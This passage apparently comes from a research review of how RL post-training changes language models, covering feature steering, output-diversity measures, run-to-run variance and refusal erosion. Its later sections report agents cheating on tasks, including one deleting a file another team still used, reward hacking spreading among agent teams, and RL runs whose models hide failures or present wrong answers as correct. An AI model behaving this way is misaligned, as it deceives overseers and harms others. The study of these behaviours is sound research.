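The controls are better than in most studies of this kind. For two RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20% to 28%, and replacing the learned directions with random ones of equal length made the hybrid worse than the base model. The RL hybrids steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, and the base model generated the rest without steering.

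This is good evidence that the base can carry out much of the reasoning if each step is triggered at the right time. It does not prove that RL taught only timing, because the learned directions were trained on the RL model's tokens and could push the base into states it would never reach on its own. The average also hides weaker results on the two harder problem sets, where the hybrids of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter RL models recovered only about half of the gain. The rest could come from new mechanisms or from old ones that a single fixed direction cannot trigger. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty about the low SFT figures.

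Du and colleagues found that steering a base model can reproduce an apparent RL gain that is mostly better formatting. They counted an answer as strictly correct only if it was right and inside the required tags. Steering the base model with the features that RL had strengthened raised its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% and its use of tags from 9.2% to 60.0%. The RL model scored 17.5% and 53.3%. Steering in random directions did not produce the same peak. Accuracy without the formatting requirement changed only modestly, though RL raised it from 30.0% to 40.8% in a later run of 2,000 steps.

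### Reasoning models trained by SFT

Two further studies examine models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so they don't measure the effect of RL. In one of them, on transcoder adapters, Hu and colleagues classified the adapter features automatically and linked only 8.6% to reasoning, compared with 37% to technical subjects and 48% to general language.

Researchers traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 5,623 features, 2.4% of the total. Removing these features cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of responses. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four tests but fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest mathematics test. Adding the same features to a model with the original MLPs made it hesitate often, while adding or removing up to 50,000 random features had less effect. These features therefore produce the hesitation, but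 much of that hesitation seems unnecessary for finding the answer.

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on an 8-billion-parameter model of the same kind and its base model. Both shared features and features specific to the tuned model affected the probability of "wait". Steering with each of four features on 100 mathematics problems made responses 21% to 45% longer, whether the feature normally promoted or suppressed "wait". Longer responses may therefore be a general effect of steering. Steering in a random direction would have tested this.

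### Why the results conflict

| Study | Skill tested | Features | Intervention | Random control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Questions outside mathematics | More active after RL | Remove, or amplify in base | None reported | Large |
| Shportko and colleagues | Tool calls | Reserved for RL model | Amplify in RL model | None reported | Large |
| Fujisawa and Kondo | Mathematics | Specific to one side | Remove | Yes | None detected |
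| Du and colleagues | Mathematics | More active after RL | Amplify in base | Yes | Large for format, modest for accuracy |

The missing random controls are the simplest explanation for why Shi and colleagues' results conflict with those of Fujisawa and Kondo. Both studies used models of about 4 billion parameters trained with GRPO on mathematics. Without a control, part of the effect Shi and colleagues found could come from general damage to the RL model or from the base model switching to correct answers by chance.

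But the two studies also removed different kinds of features. Fujisawa and Kondo removed features that seemed specific to one model, while Shi and colleagues chose features by how much more active they became, so their selection could include shared features. Both results could be correct if RL works mainly by making models use shared features more.

Shportko and colleagues probably found such a strong effect because they studied tool calls, which begin with a fixed marker. One direction that makes the marker more likely can change the whole response. A correct solution to a mathematics problem depends on many steps, and no single feature is likely to control them all. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' results, in which steering reproduced the formatting much better than it improved the reasoning.

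It is less clear whether the size of the update matters. LoRA restricts the update, so Fujisawa and Kondo's model may have had fewer important changes to find, but it did have differences that recurred across seeds. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the tool-use result, because steering one feature gave at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers tested. It could matter more for mathematics, where Du and colleagues found most change in late layers and Shi and colleagues examined only the middle layer.

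### New features or new uses of old ones

The evidence so far suggests that RL puts existing features to new uses, at least in small models and with fairly short RL. The strongest support comes from Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids. Du and colleagues also tested behaviour, using 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved after RL but had got wrong before it when giving its most likely answer. With one random attempt per problem, the base model succeeded 23.5% of the time, and with 64 attempts it solved every problem.

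However, the methods are biased towards this conclusion. An SAE trained on the base model can describe an RL-tuned model only in terms of the base's features, and standard crosscoders favour features that both models share. Old features can also combine into meaningfully new behaviour. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that, in a controlled task, RL discovered valid rules beyond the basic steps. RL found many more of these rules than SFT on the model's own successful attempts did, and fewer false ones. GRPO also learns from failures, so it can suppress patterns that are common in wrong answers, even if they sometimes appear in right ones.

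If RL mostly changes when a model uses its features, a crosscoder trained on two RL-tuned models from different lineages will mainly find differences that their base models already had. Researchers would need to run the same comparison on the base models and subtract those differences.

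## Comparing what models say and do

If RL mostly changes when a model uses features it already had, the effects of RL should show up in the model's responses. Comparing responses doesn't require access to weights or activations, so researchers can also study models whose weights are private. But they measure three different things this way and often call all of them "diversity" or "homogeneity".

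### Variety, distance and rates

Variety within a model is how much its answers to one prompt differ from each other. Distance between models is how much one model's answers differ from another's. A behavioural rate is how often a model does a particular thing, such as cheating on a task, and researchers compare two models by subtracting one rate from the other.

Suppose we ask two models, A and B, to name a fruit, and every answer is "apple" or "mango". We can measure a model's variety as the chance that two of its answers differ, and the distance between the models as the chance that an answer from A differs from an answer from B.

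| | A answers "apple" | B answers "apple" | Variety within each model | Distance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After training, favourites differ | 90% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| After training, favourites agree | 90% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If the models come to favour different outputs, variety within each model falls from 0.50 to 0.18 while the distance between them grows from 0.50 to 0.82. Evidence that each model has become repetitive therefore doesn't show that the models have become alike.

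In the last row, A and B had identical probabilities before training and again after it, so they can't have moved closer together, yet the average distance between their answers fell from 0.50 to 0.18. It fell because the average includes the variety within each model's answers. Subtracting that variety gives a distance of 0 before training and, after training, 0.64 if the models' favourite answers differ or 0 if they agree.

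The rate of a behavior can change even when variety and distance barely do. If training taught only model B to recommend a certain mattress in a fifth of its answers about sleep, a comparison on prompts about fruit would show no difference. Even on questions about sleep, most pairs of answers would look the same as before.

### Agreement on mistakes

For questions with known answers, the simplest comparison is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. This share is high for any two accurate models, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

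expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, and the expected agreement is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. It is 50% for two models that are 50% accurate and 82% for two that are 90% accurate. If RL raised both models' accuracy from 50% to 90%, expected agreement would rise by 32 points without their mistakes becoming more alike. If the two 90% accurate models agreed on 91% of questions, error consistency would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5.

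Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different answers. Goel and colleagues therefore propose chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

expected = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) / (m − 1)

The sum runs over the options o, m is the number of options, and q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA combines the observed and expected agreement the same way error consistency does.

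For example, suppose two models answer four-option questions, always with full confidence. Both are wrong on the same 20% of questions but choose different wrong options. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum. For CAPA, the observed agreement is 0.80 and the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653, so the score is 0.42.

With CAPA, as in the fruit example, a loss of variety can look like convergence. This weakness matters for RL, which tends to make models more decisive. Suppose two identical models give each option of every two-option question a probability of 0.5. Observed and expected agreement are both 0.5, so CAPA is 0. If training then makes both models fully confident in the same answers, half of which are right, CAPA rises to 1, even though the models were identical before and after training.

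Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared finished models, so the trend could come from any stage of training. They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, marked as correct 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge still tended to score higher after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

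### Embedding distance needs a reference point

Open-ended prompts have no correct answer, so researchers usually embed the responses with a separate network and compare the embeddings. The embedding distance between two responses is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Jiang, Chai and colleagues used such comparisons in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) to argue that models repeat themselves and that different models give strikingly similar answers.

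Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline for similarity. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. But any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 when they responded to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold that Jiang and colleagues used to identify convergence.

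The objection weakens the evidence but does not remove it. The original same-prompt pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also confirm that answers are concentrated. Of the metaphors for time they collected from 15 models, 80.5% involved a river. They reject the original description of two clusters, a river and a weaver, because the other answers were spread over many comparisons. They have no answers from people to the same prompts, so they leave open how unusual this concentration is.

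*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking for a single word and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers to that prompt, while 31% of people in an older psychological survey gave it as their first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories shared by the two studies. The comparison is rough because the survey asked American undergraduates for lists, but it supports the view that models' answers are unusually concentrated, at least for one-word choices.

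### Twenty-five measures instead of one

Embedding distance also misses much of what people notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues had eight people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with their ratings of meaning and 0.140 with their ratings of form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence gave a correlation of 0.606 with meaning. In one pair, both answers explained what a linear graph is, but one defined it as a closed loop, contradicting its own example. The pair's embedding similarity was 0.852, but people rated it 2 out of 5.

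Qiu and colleagues therefore used 25 measures covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They applied them to 18 models, with at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 open-ended prompts. To put the measures on a common scale, they define a normalized similarity:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between answers from the same model to the same prompt, and D_inter is the average distance between answers from different models to the same prompt. D_random is the average for pairs drawn at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 if another model's answers are no further away than a model's own, and 0 if they are as far away as random answers. For embedding distance,

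N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.905

This was the highest value of the 25. Sentence matching scored 0.805, and BLEU, which counts shared phrases, scored 0.341. The lowest values were for whether answers open with a stock phrase such as "Great question" (0.115) and whether they close with one (0.101). The models' answers were thus similar in content but differed in wording and presentation.

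D_inter is 74% larger than D_intra, even though an N of 0.905 sounds close to identical. N is high largely because random pairs are so far apart, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to easy reference points applies here too. If answers to one prompt that express different ideas had an average distance of 0.30, using that as the reference instead of 0.895 would lower N to 0.62. Qiu and colleagues treat N as a relative ranking and report the raw distances beside it.

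Subtracting the raw distance D_intra from D_inter leaves 0.075. For cosine distance, this difference is half the squared distance between two models' average embeddings, averaged over pairs of models and prompts. The other 0.101, more than half of D_inter, would remain even if all 18 models were identical.

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

Qiu and colleagues tracked five families (Gemma, Qwen, Olmo, GLM and Granite) using 15 of the models, one per family per year from 2024 to 2026. The distance within models changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them.

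| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding distance | −10.0% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| Length of response | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock opening phrases | +85.1% |
| Stock closing phrases | +169.0% |

Models grew more alike on only seven of the measures that changed, and embedding distance was one of them. Researchers who used only embedding distance would have reported general convergence.

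Another measure, the difference between two answers in how common their words are, shows the same pattern in real models as the fruit example. The difference fell from 0.097 to 0.080 for answers from the same model and rose from 0.138 to 0.183 for answers from different models. Each model became more consistent in its choice of common or rare words, while the models came to differ more from one another in that choice.

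These trends are hard to attribute to RL because the models' sizes and architectures changed between years, and the 2026 Olmo model was trained with DPO but not RL.

### Similarity at each training stage

Comparing checkpoints from before and after each training stage better isolates the effect of RL. Qiu and colleagues did this for one pair of lineages, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The embedding distance between the two models was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. The excess divergence across the RL stage is therefore 0.164 − 0.172 = −0.008, which means the models converged slightly.

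Two other studies measured nearly the same checkpoints in different ways. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured the embedding similarity among a model's 50 answers to each of 100 prompts. Parikh scored one-word answers by their average surprisal, the −log₂ of an answer's probability among the pooled answers of his 105 models. Each additional bit means a model's answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models' answers.

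| Measure | Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance between models (Qiu and colleagues) | Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B | 0.252 | 0.172 | 0.164 |
| Embedding distance within a model (Fortier and colleagues) | Olmo 3 7B | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.169 |
| | Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.294 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Surprisal in bits (Parikh) | Olmo 3 7B | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

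Much of the convergence between the two models may come from each repeating itself more. Averaged over the two models, the distance within a model fell by 25% during DPO and 4% during RL, while the distance between models fell by 32% and 5%. The studies used different embedding models and prompts, so one set of figures cannot be subtracted from the other, but the similar pattern is a reason to doubt that the fall from 0.172 to 0.164 shows the two models approaching each other.

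Whether RL moves models closer together or further apart also depends on the measure. During RL, Olmo's one-word answers moved slightly towards those of other models, and Tülu's moved slightly away. Qiu and colleagues found that differences in headers and in stock opening and closing phrases had grown further by the end of RLVR, while differences in the density of lists had shrunk. All these changes are small, and without repeated runs of each recipe, nobody knows which exceed the noise floor.

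### Where the variety goes

The larger changes come before RL. In Parikh's tests of a bigger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% during SFT. It was 58% after DPO and 57% after RL. Part of the increase during SFT is just the model learning to answer the question. When he instead compared the probabilities that the base models gave to about six common answers, they already ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

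Fortier and colleagues argue that SFT mostly reveals preferences from pretraining. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich, and then asked it for metaphors about time. The model did not pick up the sandwich comparison from one example, but it did use it when the example was repeated five to seven times. When a single example contained a comparison the model already favoured, the model used that comparison much more often.

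They also got pretrained models to produce repetitive answers by starting the text with "Sure! Happy to help." Llama 3.1 8B then compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different most common comparison for nostalgia. This is strong evidence that pretrained models can already be repetitive, and weaker evidence that they already give the same answers as each other. Sample answers from Olmo 3 after SFT, DPO and RL all compare time to a river, so its most common comparison may have changed during fine-tuning, though the prompt was also different.

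Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several branches of Olmo 3 7B with a shared base model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 task sets and measured the embedding distances between each model's answers. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
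|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The effect of RL seems to depend on the training that came before it. In the Think branch, SFT on answers from two other models had already removed most of the variety, and RL restored a little. The Instruct branch had more variety left before RL, which then removed some of it. The changes on particular tasks can be much larger than the averages. For example, RL on the Instruct branch removed 37% of the base model's variety on school mathematics problems.

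The RL-Zero figure is weaker evidence that RL preserves variety than it seems. The RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of the same school mathematics problems correctly on one attempt, which is close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%. A longer or more effective RL run might have removed more variety.

Some loss of variety is also desirable, because wrong answers are often varied. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on one programming test, where nearly all the lost variety had been among wrong answers.

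### Why targeted tests are needed

Requests for metaphors or fruit give a model little opportunity to cheat, so none of these comparisons would reveal whether it does. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

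The total variation distance between two models' output distributions on a task is at least the difference in their rates of any behaviour on it. Averaged over the 25 scenarios, the total variation between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is therefore at least 0.62. Total variation is usually close to 1 for long responses. The rate difference is more informative because it identifies a behaviour that accounts for much of the distance.

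Models with similar cheating rates can still behave differently, however. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, as does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 0.8% and 1.1% on average, but we would need each model's rate per scenario to tell whether they cheat in the same ones.

How much models differ depends on the test and on which models are compared. The UK's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks and counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a difference between two of these rates is about 2 points, so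 the three OpenAI models are hard to tell apart.

The same models can also cheat at very different rates in different settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six frontier models working as teams of agents. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record of their teammates' work. The gap came from what the agents had seen, not a difference in training.

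Deciding what counts as cheating is another source of error. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in tasks so that software can detect whether an agent used one. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges are lenient towards similar models when marking answers. If they are equally lenient when looking for cheating, part of a measured gap between lineages could come from the choice of judge.

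### Why released models can't isolate the effect of RL

Measuring excess divergence requires knowing the distance between two models before RL, but comparing released models gives only the distance afterwards. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, 7.2 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. If their base models had cheated in 30% and 1% of runs respectively, RL would have narrowed the gap from 29 points to about 7. If both base models had cheated in 8% of runs, RL would have created the gap.

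Even with measurements of the pretrained models, training stages other than RL could be the cause. CyberScoop reports that researchers at the AI Security Institute found cheating was unrelated to capability and suspect training and alignment techniques, which include SFT and DPO as well as RL. Models from one developer can also differ greatly. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, so three of Google's models cover most of the range from 0.8% to 62.8%.

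Similarity between released models is no easier to explain, because developers often train on answers from other developers' models. Lineages with separate pretraining may therefore share teachers, which can make them alike before RL begins. For example, the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the data for Olmo 3 Instruct included answers from several GPT models.

The settings companies use to run their models also affect the results. Parikh tested 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning first. Turning reasoning off raised their average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, meaning the same weights gave less conventional answers. He also set all 105 models to give only their most likely answers, but the services hosting 47 of them appeared to ignore the setting. A difference between two models may therefore partly reflect how their hosts run them.

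Two DeepSeek models in Parikh's study descend from the same pretraining run, so differences in pretraining can't explain why their answers differ. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7, and their most common answers differed in 40 categories. But v3.2 had been through continued training as well as a new RL recipe, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from RL.

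## Do parallel training runs end up in different places after RL?

RL runs with the same starting model and recipe can reach similar accuracy but differ widely in behaviour that the reward doesn't cover. Small differences between starting models can also grow during RL. The best argument for convergence is that RL on many kinds of task may teach every model to seek reward, but the evidence for this comes mainly from checkpoints of one run and from theory.

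### Separate pretraining runs before RL

If two models imitated the same text perfectly, their output distributions would be identical. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how close real pretraining runs come to this. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with five runs per size that differed only in random seed. At many points in training, they calculated the KL divergence between the runs' next-token predictions on the same text. The runs did not approach each other steadily:

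| Training steps | What the models are learning | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is, regardless of context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | How to use context better | Falls slowly in larger models |

The rise in the third phase is surprising because every model kept getting better at predicting text. An invented example shows how this can happen. The right next word has a probability of 0.9 in each of two contexts, and two models that ignore context both give it 0.5. One model then learns the correct probability in the first context, and the other learns it in the second. Each model's average distance from the correct probability has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2, but the distance between the models has grown from 0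 to 0.4. They agree again only when both have learned the correct probability in both contexts.

Larger models reconverged faster, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they began. The runs agreed well on frequent tokens and function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they ended further apart than they were with random weights. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the trend with size is probably a better guide to modern models than the final distances.

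Fehlauer and colleagues call Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis an even stronger claim because it extends to internal representations. After correction for chance, the evidence supports it for close neighbours but much less for overall similarity.

Imitation therefore makes separate runs only partly alike. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared what models from different pretraining runs refuse to do and found that their safety behaviour differs too.

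### Twenty runs of one RL recipe

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of how much RL runs differ by chance. The main task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, for example, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5 − 2, which a program can check exactly.

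They measured the solve rate and the failure disclosure rate, which is the share of failed attempts in which the model admits it failed. In the other failed attempts, the model either stops without comment or presents a wrong answer as correct.

The base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B after SFT on examples that included admissions of failure, admitted 67.7% of its failures. The researchers then ran GRPO from this base 20 times, for 300 steps each. The reward depended on solving the problem, with no direct reward for admitting failure and no KL penalty. The runs differed only in the order of the prompts and the random sampling of responses.

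| Base model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | nearly the full range | 46–61% |

In the first row, the standard deviation was 18.9 points for disclosure and 4.8 points for the solve rate. If both follow a bell curve, two runs picked at random would differ on average by about 21 points in disclosure and about 5 points in solve rate. These gaps are the noise floors for this base model and recipe.

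The average shows almost none of this variation. Mean disclosure after RL was 62.8%, only 4.9 percentage points below the base model, with ten runs above the base and ten below. A researcher with just one run could have concluded that RL makes the model much more or much less open about its failures, depending on the run.

Mendi and Bent (2026) had the same problem when comparing rewards in *Why2Speak*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Training with a reward for accuracy gave a score of 0.520, and adding a reward for relying on its stated reasoning gave 0.549. Scores for the same reward varied enough between seeds to explain this difference, so the added reward may not have helped.

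### How tiny differences grow

Feng and colleagues next tested how small a difference can change where a run ends up. They kept the seed and the data fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch into smaller pieces. With exact arithmetic, this would not have changed the updates. But computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In a common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

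Disclosure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8% across six ways of dividing the batch, while the solve rate stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. Repeating a run without changing anything produced exactly the same model in all five attempts. Rounding differences alone can therefore produce nearly the whole spread found across seeds.

The runs can also diverge late in training. In another experiment, the researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later responses. By step 300, disclosure in the ten copies ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%.

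That was the widest spread in eight such tests. The median standard deviation was 10 points, about half the figure for 20 full runs. If differences built up through many small, independent steps, the second half of training alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 points. The typical result is roughly what one would expect if chance acted throughout training and no single early step decided the outcome.

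On-policy training probably amplifies small differences between runs, much as GRPO can make an arbitrary correct answer dominant. A model that happens to admit failure slightly more often also trains on more admissions. SFT on a fixed set of examples doesn't have this feedback loop.

GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, including tokens that had no effect on the answer. When a group contains both solved and failed attempts, the failed ones have a negative advantage, so the update makes any admissions they contain less likely. Feng and colleagues found this adverse signal in all 517 groups where it could arise. Shielding the admissions from it raised disclosure by 19 points on average in a pilot with three pairs of runs. But larger follow-up experiments did not show that shielding reliably reduces the differences between runs, so the signal can change how much runs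 disclose without explaining why they differ.

### Clear cues make habits reproducible

The instability also occurs in behavior unrelated to honesty. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question." The training examples included the phrase, but nothing in the prompt determined when to use it. After RL, it appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run.

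They then ended each prompt with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B" and trained the model to open with the phrase when the marker was A and leave it out when the marker was B. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300. The phrase was the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from how clearly training specified when to use it.

Disclosure falls between these two extremes. It is triggered by the model's own failure, which the model must first detect. But a nonsense sentence about a copper kettle, also tied to failure, was relatively stable across runs, so the need to detect failure is not enough to explain why disclosure varies so much.

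The format of the response may be part of the explanation. In the Countdown experiments, models almost always reached a point where an admission could begin (median probability 95.2%), but they differed widely in whether they then made one. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them more consistent. For these models, starting the admission seems to have been a bigger obstacle than lacking evidence of failure. In other tasks and formats, a different step was the weakest, so the paragraph break does not generally show whether a model knows it has failed.

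### Larger models and exceptions

The contrast between accuracy and disclosure is less clear in larger models. Across 19 runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, disclosure had a standard deviation of 28.1 points, but the solve rate also varied more than in the small models. False claims of success ranged from 2% to 59% of failures, compared with 9% to 28% in the 20 runs with smaller models.

Feng and colleagues skipped the SFT stage for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and instead asked for failure reports in the prompt. Across the eight runs, a strict automatic detector found admissions in 5.6% to 62.8% of failures. Calibrating the detector against blind readings of the responses changed this range to 17.3% to 100%. Solve rates ranged from 30.2% to 61.9%, so some runs learned the task better than others. The variation therefore does not depend on first teaching the model to report failure by SFT,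 but these runs are weaker evidence that disclosure is much less reproducible than accuracy.

Among small models, runs with a stabilized version of PPO varied less in disclosure than GRPO runs did, and smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the large spread. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise floor for each model, recipe and behaviour.

### Anchoring runs to their shared base

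Two runs from the same base model can end no further apart than the sum of their distances from it, so keeping each run close to the base should also keep the runs close to each other. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for moving away from the base model's output distribution. They applied the penalty only to failed responses in the correct format, so the model could still change how it wrote successful ones.

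In the 1.5-billion-parameter Countdown runs, the penalty cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 18.9 to 8.9 points. Part of this drop occurred because the penalty also slowed learning. Earlier checkpoints of the original runs that solved as many problems as the runs with the penalty had a standard deviation of 13.9 points, so the penalty reduced the spread by 36% at equal performance.

The effect of anchoring on the solve rate varied. On the shortest-path task, the spread fell to about 30% of its original size, and the solve rate dropped by about 8 points. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, the spread fell from 28.1 to 9.0 points, while the solve rate rose by 6.9 points. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent endings from 21% to 2%. Anchoring therefore seems to have little downside at the larger size, but this result comes from one model on one task.

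Most of the benefit came from anchoring the reasoning before the admission. Anchoring only that part of failed responses roughly halved the spread, while anchoring a short stretch around the admission had no detectable effect. The penalty on the short stretch may have been too weak because it covers few tokens. The model also has to change its reasoning to solve more problems, which may be why anchoring often lowers accuracy.

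Keeping the penalty on also made training less sensitive to chance later in the run. Among continuations of ten anchored runs from step 150, those that kept the penalty varied less than half as much as those that dropped it. Adding the penalty only halfway through an unanchored run had no clear effect.

For models from different lineages, a penalty of this kind would keep each model close to its own base model. It could reduce the differences that arise by chance during RL, but it does nothing to remove the differences the models started with.

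### Matched models that respond differently to the same RL

*Similar Models Learn Differently* shows how a difference between starting models can stay hidden until RL. The researchers copied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on about 49 billion tokens, then finished pretraining each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source. One copy trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text that combined harmful scenarios and unsafe draft responses with critiques of those drafts. All the copies then went through the same SFT.

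After SFT, these two models were within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability, and the safety-text model was not ahead on any of them. Both then learned through GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to refusal. They learned it equally well, but refusal of harmful requests fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 in the safety-text model.

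The gap in refusal therefore grew from about 1 point to roughly 10 during RL. This is positive excess divergence on one behaviour, even though both models moved in the same direction. They might still have converged if training had continued until neither refused anything.

The gap grew despite a KL penalty, but the penalty covered only the mathematics prompts, the same limitation that Luo and colleagues identified.

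The result is an average over three seeds, which may be enough because refusal appears to vary less by chance than disclosure did. In a parallel experiment with DPO, the two models lost 32.2 and 24.0 points of refusal, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.8 and 0.1. A gap of 10 points could therefore easily be noise for one behaviour and a clear effect for another.

In further DPO experiments, copies whose training ended on mathematics, educational text or general writing about values gained little or no protection, so extra training alone did not cause the effect. The safety text also had to come last, since the protection disappeared when training continued on 500 million tokens of web text. The effect nearly disappeared when the final stage of training was only a few hundredths of a percent as long as the training before it.

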